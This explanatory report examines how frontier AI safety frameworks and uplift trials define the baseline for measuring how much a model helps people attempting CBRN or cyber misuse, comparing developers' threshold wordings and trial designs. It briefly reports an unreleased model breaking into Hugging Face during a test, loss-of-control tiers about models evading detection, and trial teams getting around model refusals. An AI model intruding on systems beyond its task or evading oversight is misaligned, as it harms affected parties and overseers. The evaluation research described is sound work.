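# Reference baselines for measuring uplift in frontier AI capability thresholds

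## What uplift means and what a baseline consists of

In AI safety, uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with an AI model and what a similar person can achieve without it. The concern is severe misuse, especially chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer systems. Several companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, have promised stronger safeguards once a model gives enough uplift to people attempting such misuse. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline, which is what people can achieve without the model.

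### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Developers make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum technical report on industry practice, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their titles vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats them as one kind of document. It says each should contain a way of identifying risks, a maximum level of risk the company will accept, the measures that keep risk below that level, and rules on who decides and who verifies.

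A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the generic example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons. The developer tests each new model against its thresholds and reports the tests and its decisions in a system card published with the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises these cards for summarising red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) tersely and with little detail on method.

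Many safety-critical industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which cites that figure, argues that such limits are better in principle for AI too, but that current risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on. There is little data from past incidents, and companies know the models while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Capabilities are easier to measure, but they are an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how capable and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

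Knowing that a model has a capability does not settle whether it raises the risk of misuse, though. A model may correctly answer an advanced biology question whose answer is already in a textbook. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures a would-be attacker on a ladder where expertise, money, materials and tools are existing rungs and the model matters for the rungs it adds. Developers therefore tend to word misuse thresholds in terms of help or assistance, which implies a comparison with what someone could do without the model, even where the framework leaves that comparison vague.

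### Difference, ratio and odds

Suppose that 10% of a group complete a task without a model, and that 30% of a similar group complete it with one. There are two common ways to state the uplift:

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

The difference here is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 3. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as U = HAI/H, the performance of a human with AI divided by that of a human alone. A value of 1 means no gain. They argue that because a ratio has no units, it allows comparison between tasks scored differently.

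Some studies report odds instead. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with participants who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is usually less than 4.7 times the success rate. It would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, and a 50% rate to about 82%.

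The choice of measure can change the impression a result makes, as these invented figures show:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | infinite | infinite |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but the model adds a hundred times as many successes in the first as in the second. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

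A high baseline, by contrast, limits how large the ratio can be. If 60% of people succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 1.7, even if everyone succeeds with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. That ratio is impossible to reach if more than a fifth of participants succeed unaided.

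In the last row the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that someone can now do what they previously couldn't, and want it to receive the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, this result could occur by chance. If the true unaided success rate is 10%, a group of ten people will have no successes about a third of the time. Readers can avoid most of these problems if a report gives both success rates and the group sizes.

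### The parts of a baseline

A baseline described only as "no model" is incomplete. A researcher must also specify the people, the tools they may use, the date at which those tools are fixed, and the task and its scoring.

The group using the model and the group working without it must have similar expertise. If trained biologists used the model and untrained students worked without it, the gap between their results would mix the effect of training with the effect of the model. Random assignment avoids this, but the result applies only to the kind of people tested, since a model that helps a novice through a hard step may not help an expert at all. Developers' thresholds for cyberattacks often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Skill in using AI also matters. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed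 for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after some years of practice with it. A trial measures users' current skill, though safety decisions often depend on the skill they would have after that practice.

The control group, meaning the participants who work without the model under test, usually still has some tools. Vaccaro and colleagues would give it web search, documentation and other ordinary resources, so that the trial does not understate what people can do without the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting model evaluations, warns that such a control group still leaves many choices open and that AI is now present in search engines and online text. Participants can also use commercial models after hours. If a quarter of the control group in the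 example secretly used an equally good model, its success rate would rise from 10% to 15%. The measured uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 15, and the ratio from 3 to 2, with no change in the model.

The description of a baseline should include its date, because a tool such as internet search was different in 2022 from what it is in 2026. A pre-AI baseline uses the tools available before modern AI models, or before some fixed early date. A post-AI baseline uses the tools available now, including AI models already on the market. The same model can give large uplift over a pre-AI baseline and almost none over a post-AI baseline.

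A full description of a baseline also includes the task and how it is scored. The protocol study that CSIS cites measured writing, while the laboratory trial it also cites, with 153 participants, found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage procedure. The two studies need not conflict, because a person can write a sound plan and fail to carry it out. Time limits and incentives also affect the result, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that proper incentives may dramatically change how participants perform. Ratios are harder to interpret when scoring gives partial credit, because doubling such a score does not mean doubling the chance of success. The comparisons across tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues hope for therefore need care.

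Their own table of published studies includes two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that asked participants to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons. The table gives a ratio of 2.1 for the trial in that model's system card and 1.5 for the trial in the later card for Claude Opus 4. It lists only the first as statistically significant. It gives no sample size for either trial, so the difference could be due to chance, different participants or different scoring.

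### Comparison condition and expert yardstick

Researchers use "baseline" for two quantities. One is the comparison condition, which is what people achieve without the model, and only this one can be used to measure uplift. The other is the expert yardstick, which is the score of human specialists on a test. Developers use it to judge the score of a model or of a novice working with one.

If specialists succeed at the task in the running example 60% of the time, novices with the model, at 30%, fall well short of them. That gap would be the same if novices without the model had succeeded 29% of the time, but the uplift would be 1 percentage point instead of 20.

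According to the Frontier Model Forum, when novices using a model score well below experts, developers take this as evidence that a technical obstacle remains. The Forum acknowledges that this argument assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. For uplift itself, the Forum points to the gap in performance between participants with the model and a control group with conventional resources.

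Uplift also remains unknown when a model outscores specialists on its own, because a novice may not know what to ask it. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The AI-alone condition helps researchers tell whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's output. It also lets them calculate a second ratio, synergy, which is the joint result divided by the better of the two separate results. If the model alone succeeded 40% of the time in the running example, uplift would still be threefold, but synergy would be 0.75. Novices using the model would do worse than the model alone, and more practised users might do better than the novices.

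*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for such trials, notes another source of confusion, which is that some researchers use "baseline" to mean a measurement of the same participants before they receive the model. Because people improve with practice, comparing their performance before and after does not isolate the model's effect the way a comparison with a randomly assigned control group does.

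### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, and absolute risk is the total. If ten people a year attempt some harmful act, with the success rates used above, on average one succeeds without the model and three succeed with it. The absolute risk is then three successes a year, and the marginal risk is two. Both figures depend on the number of attempts, which an uplift study does not measure and which might rise once success becomes more likely.

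Mature safety-critical industries judge the severity and likelihood of harm against criteria they set in advance. Frontier AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). This approach has precedents, including a European transport principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

Marginal risk appeals to developers because a company can change what its own model adds but can do little about attacks that would happen anyway. A controlled trial also measures a difference directly, whereas an absolute figure requires estimates of how many people would try and how they would fare outside the study. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider marginal risk usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. Where AI creates a new danger, there is no existing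 risk to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the same exception. It uses historical frequencies and incident reports to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates what the models add, but it finds no such baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

Measured uplift depends on the choice of baseline. Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, and if so, whether a company's own systems count or only those of its competitors. If each new model is only required to add little risk beyond the last one, total risk can keep growing even though each increase looks small. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also raises this danger.

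### The word "uplift" and how to report it

Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares several usages. RAND means any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, ties uplift studies to the ways bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage is similar, with a focus on CBRN risks, but lacks a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word and has applied it to gains from one model version to the next, without comparing human performance. The evidence for that usage is a single 2024 system card, and OpenAI has also measured uplift in human performance. Vaccaro and colleagues list an OpenAI study that put 100 participants into groups of 25.

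The word "uplift" also presupposes that performance went up. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some studies find no gain, but they keep it because it is the label most people now recognise. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect", which covers a gain, a loss or no change, and recommends that researchers always name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual (the condition without the system). A longer template for results adds the size of the effect with a confidence interval, the study period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. In that form, the running example would read roughly: "Among adults with no laboratory training, access to model X raised the share who completed task Y within two weeks from 10% to 30%, compared with web search without AI answers; claims about experts or other tasks need further evidence."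 This is clumsier than "threefold uplift", but it specifies the people, tools and task, and the baseline lacks only the date of the search tools.

Methodologists disagree about how strong the statistical evidence must be. Published trials have had groups of eight or ten people. With ten in each group, success rates of 10% and 30% mean one success against three, a difference that chance can easily produce. Vaccaro and colleagues consider it worse to overlook a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm, so they ask for trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, at the usual significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a much stricter level of 0.005 for new causal claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift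 studies and favours a rich description of how people's behaviour changes, on the ground that regulators do not currently face a go-or-no-go decision. Developers with capability thresholds do face one, so description alone is not enough for them. The stricter level is also risky for them, because a developer that adds safeguards only after a trial has proved uplift at 0.005 could run a small study, find nothing conclusive and carry on without them.

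## The baselines written into developers' safety frameworks

A threshold would have to specify the people helped, the tools they would otherwise use and the date of those tools to require safeguards at a definite amount of uplift. OpenAI specifies all three in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Amazon and Microsoft describe the tools but give no date, Google and Anthropic describe mainly the people, and OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe neither the people nor the tools.

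### The tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

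OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help they would not otherwise have had, which OpenAI judges against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

The 2021 date probably matters most. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the comparison leaves out everything that people have since learnt to do with chatbots. If a new model gives novices the same help as a chatbot already on the market, that help still counts as uplift, because nobody had it in 2021. This is a pre-AI baseline, although OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3, an early language model, in 2021, and a literal reader could include it among that year's tools. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI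 all but rules out this reading. It tracks an area only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools and resources, such as those of 2021, "without access to frontier AI". The ambiguity makes little practical difference, since GPT-3 was far weaker than current models.

"Unlimited access" raises the baseline somewhat, because the imagined novice can read every paywalled journal and use every specialist database, which an ordinary novice in 2021 could not do. But OpenAI does not define "tools", so it is unclear whether the word covers commercial laboratory services, specialist software or advice from a human expert. If it did cover expert advice, few models would add much to that advice.

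The description of a novice is also ambiguous, because it does not specify which training is relevant. A chemistry graduate might or might not count as a novice for a biological threat. OpenAI's wording covers only the creation of a weapon, which is narrower than the Frontier Model Forum's generic example, where the model helps people both create and deploy one. OpenAI's tests nevertheless cover five stages, from the first idea to release.

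"Meaningful" is not defined numerically, so the wording would not establish whether a model that raised novices' success from 10% to 30% had done enough to qualify. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI says the determination draws on test scores and also reflects "holistic judgment".

OpenAI defines High against the 2021 baseline, but it can clear a model without measuring anything against that baseline. It begins with automated tests, which it describes as proxies, and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a threshold may have been reached. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High and recommend nothing further, even though no one has compared novices using the model with a control group using the tools of 2021. The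 Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower studies, including laboratory trials, which could make that comparison.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology does not specify a baseline date or which tools the baseline includes. A model can meet the threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. "Enable" suggests that the expert could not have done so without the model, but what an expert can do depends heavily on colleagues, equipment and software, none of which OpenAI specifies. A model can also meet the threshold by completing the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. That condition needs no baseline because it does not involve improving a person's performance.

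### OpenAI's researchers in 2024

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses its own researchers as the baseline instead of novices. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

The threshold identifies the people and the year but doesn't mention their tools. OpenAI's researchers had language models in 2024, so their baseline presumably includes some help from AI, unlike the biology baseline, which excludes it. OpenAI would also need to know how productive its researchers were in 2024, and the threshold doesn't specify a measure of productivity. OpenAI would measure the gain relative to those researchers and use the engineer in the comparison only to judge how large it is.

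At the Critical level, OpenAI gives two signs that a model can improve itself. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, which compares the agent with experts and does not measure uplift. The later sign is that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. This is the only threshold in the framework that quantifies the comparison with its baseline.

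### Cyber thresholds with no baseline

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI doesn't describe the attacker's skill or the tools the attacker would otherwise have.

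Only the word "existing" implies a comparison, and it doesn't specify a date. Suppose one model has already removed a bottleneck and a second model arrives with the same ability. "Existing" could refer to the obstacles attackers face today, in which case the second model removes nothing, or to the obstacles they faced before AI, in which case both models qualify.

The Critical threshold includes no baseline comparison, explicit or implied. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI first applied the threshold on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met it. The company explained the designation by what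 Astra could do with the right tools and access, and did not compare this with what attackers could do without Astra.

Thresholds of this sort are easier to test because researchers can give a model a set of targets and see what it achieves, without recruiting a control group or reconstructing an earlier internet. However, the result doesn't show how much the model adds. Some well-funded state teams may already find such flaws themselves, so a Critical model might mainly make them faster. A small criminal group could gain far more from the same model.

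OpenAI did use a baseline at an earlier step. Its "net new" test applies to all three areas, so the company must have judged that AI could enable cyber harms that the tools of around 2021 could not. It then wrote the cyber thresholds without that comparison. OpenAI also studies nuclear and radiological threats but does not track them with formal thresholds. Its stated concern is that a model might "meaningfully counterfactually enable" such a threat, which implies a comparison, but it does not specify which tools or date to compare against.

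### The planned rewrite

This wording may change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Before the announcement, OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

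OpenAI still used the existing framework when it designated Astra two weeks later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI described early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said it was working on a framework to codify them. That framework may be part of the rewrite or a separate document. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release. It does not appear to have released a new Preparedness Framework by the end of that month, which leaves the April 2025 version, and its 2021 baseline, in force.

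### Two baselines in one table

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document with its own thresholds, explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

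The newer document sorts models into three tiers of risk. For CBRN weapons, Tier 2 repeats the High biology threshold almost word for word, including its baseline of tools available in 2021, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold. Tier 1 is new and covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or only minor help to experts.

Tier 1 and Tier 2 therefore have different baselines. The Tier 1 description gives no date for its search engines, so a reader in 2026 would think of current ones, many of which show AI-written answers. Suppose that novices succeed 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 28% with today's search engines, and 30% with a new model. The model adds 2 percentage points over today's search engines, which sounds like Tier 1, but 20 points over the tools of 2021, which could well be Tier 2. OpenAI would presumably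 assign the higher tier, but the two descriptions are not mutually exclusive.

The examples beside each tier complicate this further, because an evaluator could reach different answers from them and from the definition. Those for Tier 1 include a model that troubleshoots common failures without being asked and gives specific step-by-step guidance, which is more than a search engine has traditionally done. For Tier 2, OpenAI describes the kind of information a person would get by talking to a specialist, and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. This compares the model with an expert and with the internet at no stated date, while the definition limits the baseline to the tools of 2021.

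For cyberattacks, Tier 2 reuses the language about bottlenecks and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", a description of the attacker that the Preparedness Framework lacks. OpenAI still does not specify what those organizations could do without the model. Tier 1 refers to help equivalent to publicly available resources, but it can also include material technical help with known methods of attack.

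The tiers do not include the 2024 baseline for OpenAI's researchers. The closest equivalent is under loss of control, where a Tier 2 model must have an impact broadly equivalent to that of an expert carrying out complex, sustained work, and must be able to evade detection reliably. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it regards as better handled by monitoring after release.

The two documents share some wording but define harm differently. The risks in the Frontier Governance Framework include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

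OpenAI also acknowledges that it has treated some models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule out that they had. This precaution avoids the need to prove uplift, but the baseline still determines what the developer has to rule out. It is much harder to show that a capable model adds nothing meaningful to the tools of 2021 than to show that it adds nothing to the chatbots already on sale.

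### Google's low- to medium-resourced actors

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) has two sets of thresholds. Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, while Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, concern harm that is significant but less than severe.

Google derives a critical level by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defining the level as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. This procedure does not require an estimate of what people could do without the model. Google describes these levels as points where a model may pose "heightened risk", but the definition does not specify what the risk is higher than.

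*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary on the new version, summarises the two levels for CBRN weapons. At both levels, the concern is that a model could turn actors with low to medium resources into a material threat, but the levels differ in the scale of the harm.

Resources differ from training, so two experienced biologists with little money would be low-resourced but not novices under OpenAI's definition. A wealthy group with no scientists would be novices but not low-resourced. Google's phrase also doesn't specify which tools these actors already have. Neither the general definition of a critical level nor the commentary's summary of the CBRN levels sets a date for the baseline or specifies that the comparison is with a world without generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content).

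Google makes explicit comparisons at other points in its process. To decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, it checks whether the version has new capabilities or performs materially better than the last version it assessed in full. That reference point stays fixed until the next full assessment, so several small improvements can add up and trigger one, whereas a check against only the most recent release could miss them. For models that have reached a misuse level, Google also considers rival models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

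For AI research, Google may use evidence of its own progress in accelerating that research, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this than a frontier company does. The same reasoning does not hold for weapons, where a determined attacker may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than the developer did in testing. Like OpenAI, Google looks to its own organisation when it assesses AI research, but as a source of evidence rather than a baseline year.

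### Anthropic's people with basic technical backgrounds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the people of concern as having basic technical backgrounds, a phrase also used in the Frontier Model Forum's generic example. OpenAI's definition of a novice is similar but requires the background to be relevant to the task. On its face, Anthropic's wording would include a computer science graduate who had never worked in a laboratory.

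The phrase in the policy does not specify those people's tools or a date. Anthropic has to choose both whenever it runs a trial, so the baseline is part of the trial described in the system card. Anthropic could give the next control group better search tools or a different time limit without changing the phrase.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its thresholds. More exact wording would remove part of that difficulty, because evaluators would know which comparison to make. They would still have to infer real-world uplift from small trials and imperfect proxies, and to judge how much help is significant.

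### Whatever is publicly available

The CBRN threshold in Amazon's 2025 framework requires that a model give people who are not subject-matter experts uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. The framework sets no date for this baseline, so it presumably includes whatever is public at the time of the test. A released chatbot is a publicly available tool in the ordinary sense, although Amazon does not mention AI models in that phrase.

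Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, among the existing tools against which it judges a new model's contribution. Its baseline therefore rises whenever a company releases a stronger open-weight model. It is less certain whether the baseline should include rival models that people can use only through a company's own service. These are also available to the public, but their owners can refuse requests or withdraw the models.

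Meta's 2025 text set a more demanding condition, that a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. In the example where novices' success rises from 10% to 30%, the model has tripled their chances but not uniquely enabled anything, because some novices already succeeded without it. Read literally, the condition requires the success rate without the model to be zero or close to it.

How strict this is depends on how the evaluator describes the threat. Suppose specialists can already build a weapon, and a model lets novices build it too. The model enables something new if the threat is described as a novice having the weapon, but not if it is described as anyone having it. OpenAI, which credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own criteria, addresses this explicitly in its "net new" test. An outcome counts as new if people could not previously achieve it at that scale, at that cost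 or with that type of attacker.

### Benchmarks at xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relies on benchmarks in its policy. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The resulting score describes the model alone, so it does not measure uplift, even where specialists' scores on the same questions supply an expert yardstick.

Unlike a vaguely worded uplift threshold such as "meaningful assistance," a benchmark allows a developer to state the passing score in advance and another laboratory with access to the model and the questions to repeat the test. But the developer still has to decide which score corresponds to an unacceptable increase in what people can do, and that decision requires a baseline, even if the policy doesn't include one.

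### The wordings side by side

In the table, "none" means the wording described above contains no such element. The rows for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on texts from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

| Developer and threshold | People | Tools without the model | Date | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of the time | 2021 | What counts as a tool; how much help is "meaningful" |
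| OpenAI, Critical biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | None | None | What the expert could already do |
| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | None | None | None; only "existing" bottlenecks | The attacker's skill; when a bottleneck counts as existing |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | None | None | None | How much the model adds for any given attacker |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers | None | 2024 | Which AI tools they had; how to measure their output |
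| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | None | None | 2024, for the speed of progress | What counts as equivalent progress |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 1 | Experts, for one of its conditions | Public information or search engines | None | Whether AI answers in search count |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | Same as High biology | Same as High biology | 2021 | How the undated internet in its examples fits the 2021 date |
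| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Small organizations | None | None | Their skill and existing tools |
| Google, CBRN levels | Low- to medium-resourced actors | None | None | Their training; whether they already use generative AI |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds | None; chosen for each trial | None; chosen for each trial | Which field the background is in; how much help is significant |
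| Amazon, CBRN | People who are not subject-matter experts | Other publicly available research or tools | None | Whether released AI models count |
| Microsoft, CBRN | Actors seeking such weapons | Existing tools, including open-weight models | None | Whether rivals' closed models count |
| Meta, "uniquely enable" | Depends on the threat scenario | Any means other than the model | None | Whether a known threat counts as new in a novice's hands |
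| xAI, benchmarks | None | None | None | How a score translates into uplift |

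## Internet search and older tools as the baseline

Most uplift trials compare the model with the internet. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, argues that researchers should compare a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it says is the internet. In early 2024, an internet-only control group came close to a pre-AI baseline. That is no longer true, because search engines now show AI answers and some of the pages they find are AI-generated.

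### How an internet-only trial works

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4, then the company's leading large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots). It shows each step of the method.

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the actors they worry about. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The students were more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI drew no strong conclusions about students in general.

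The researchers randomly assigned half of the 50 experts and half of the 50 students to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet and GPT-4. Randomising the two groups separately kept the number of experts equal in the two conditions. With 25 people from each group per condition, one side could still have stronger participants by chance.

The next step is to specify which tools participants may use. OpenAI's control participants could use search engines, online databases, articles and anything they already knew. Using generative AI would disqualify them, and the instructions named two AI features that Google had recently launched, Bard and the Search Generative Experience. Even in this early trial, internet access included AI tools that the researchers had to prohibit. A supervisor watched the experts' screens in person, and staff confiscated their phones. Participants in the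 GPT-4 group did not have to use the model, and a few never did. This probably reduced the measured effect, although some real attackers would also ignore a useful tool.

Researchers also choose a task and a time limit. OpenAI set five writing tasks, one for each stage from idea to release, and allowed five hours. The median participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Task difficulty matters because a model cannot add much if everyone can find the answer by searching. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends adding obstacles, such as limited time or incomplete supplies, that a control group would find hard to diagnose. These obstacles leave room for an effect to appear, but the researcher then partly sets the baseline. A harder obstacle can lower the control group's score and raise the uplift ratio even if the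 model stays the same.

Graders then score the answers blind, without knowing who had the model. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote OpenAI's tasks and scoring guide. One of its specialists marked the answers, a second expert confirmed the marks, and an automated grader checked them again. Blinding was probably imperfect, because answers from the GPT-4 group tended to be longer. OpenAI suspected the extra length might also have raised that group's completeness scores, since people who search the web don't write down every relevant detail they find.

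Finally, the researchers subtract the control group's average score from the other group's and calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

### RAND's attack-planning study

RAND, a US research organisation, published a slower and more open-ended study at about the same time. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three researchers role-play attackers writing a plan. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model, making 12 teams. The study used two unnamed models that were available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, and could not use the dark web, printed material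 or sources in languages other than English.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. They met for two days to argue over their disagreements and then scored the plans again. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would have a viability of 3, although its ordinary average is 5. The formula reflects the idea that a plan with a fatal weakness in either half is of little use.

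Internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan scored in the range that RAND called satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what language models could help with at the time.

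The evidence for that conclusion is weak. RAND's published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The upper end is more than a fifth of the internet-only average. The baseline was only four plans, and the team behind one of them used its first page to dispute the premise of its scenario. Excluding that scenario would increase the internet-only teams' lead over teams with a model from 0.22 points to about 0.56.

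Safeguards also affected the result, because one of the models refused many detailed questions and its users went back to Google. The study therefore compared the internet with a product that still had its safety training, so it did not measure how much the same model would have helped someone who had removed that training.

Team membership made a larger difference than access to a model. RAND added a team skilled at getting past models' safeguards, and that team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Two teams with little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25 even though they had models. Mouton and colleagues attribute the top score mainly to the team's careful reading of published research and say the model contributed little. They also caution that only four experts scored that plan, without the discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.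 When teams vary this much, a trial of 12 teams can detect only a very large effect.

The finding applied to the models of 2023. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that newer models increase the risk of biological weapons in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

### Whether "not significant" meant no uplift

In OpenAI's trial, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it. The difference for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make participants faster, and they did not rate the tasks as easier. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

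The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the experts' larger gain does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

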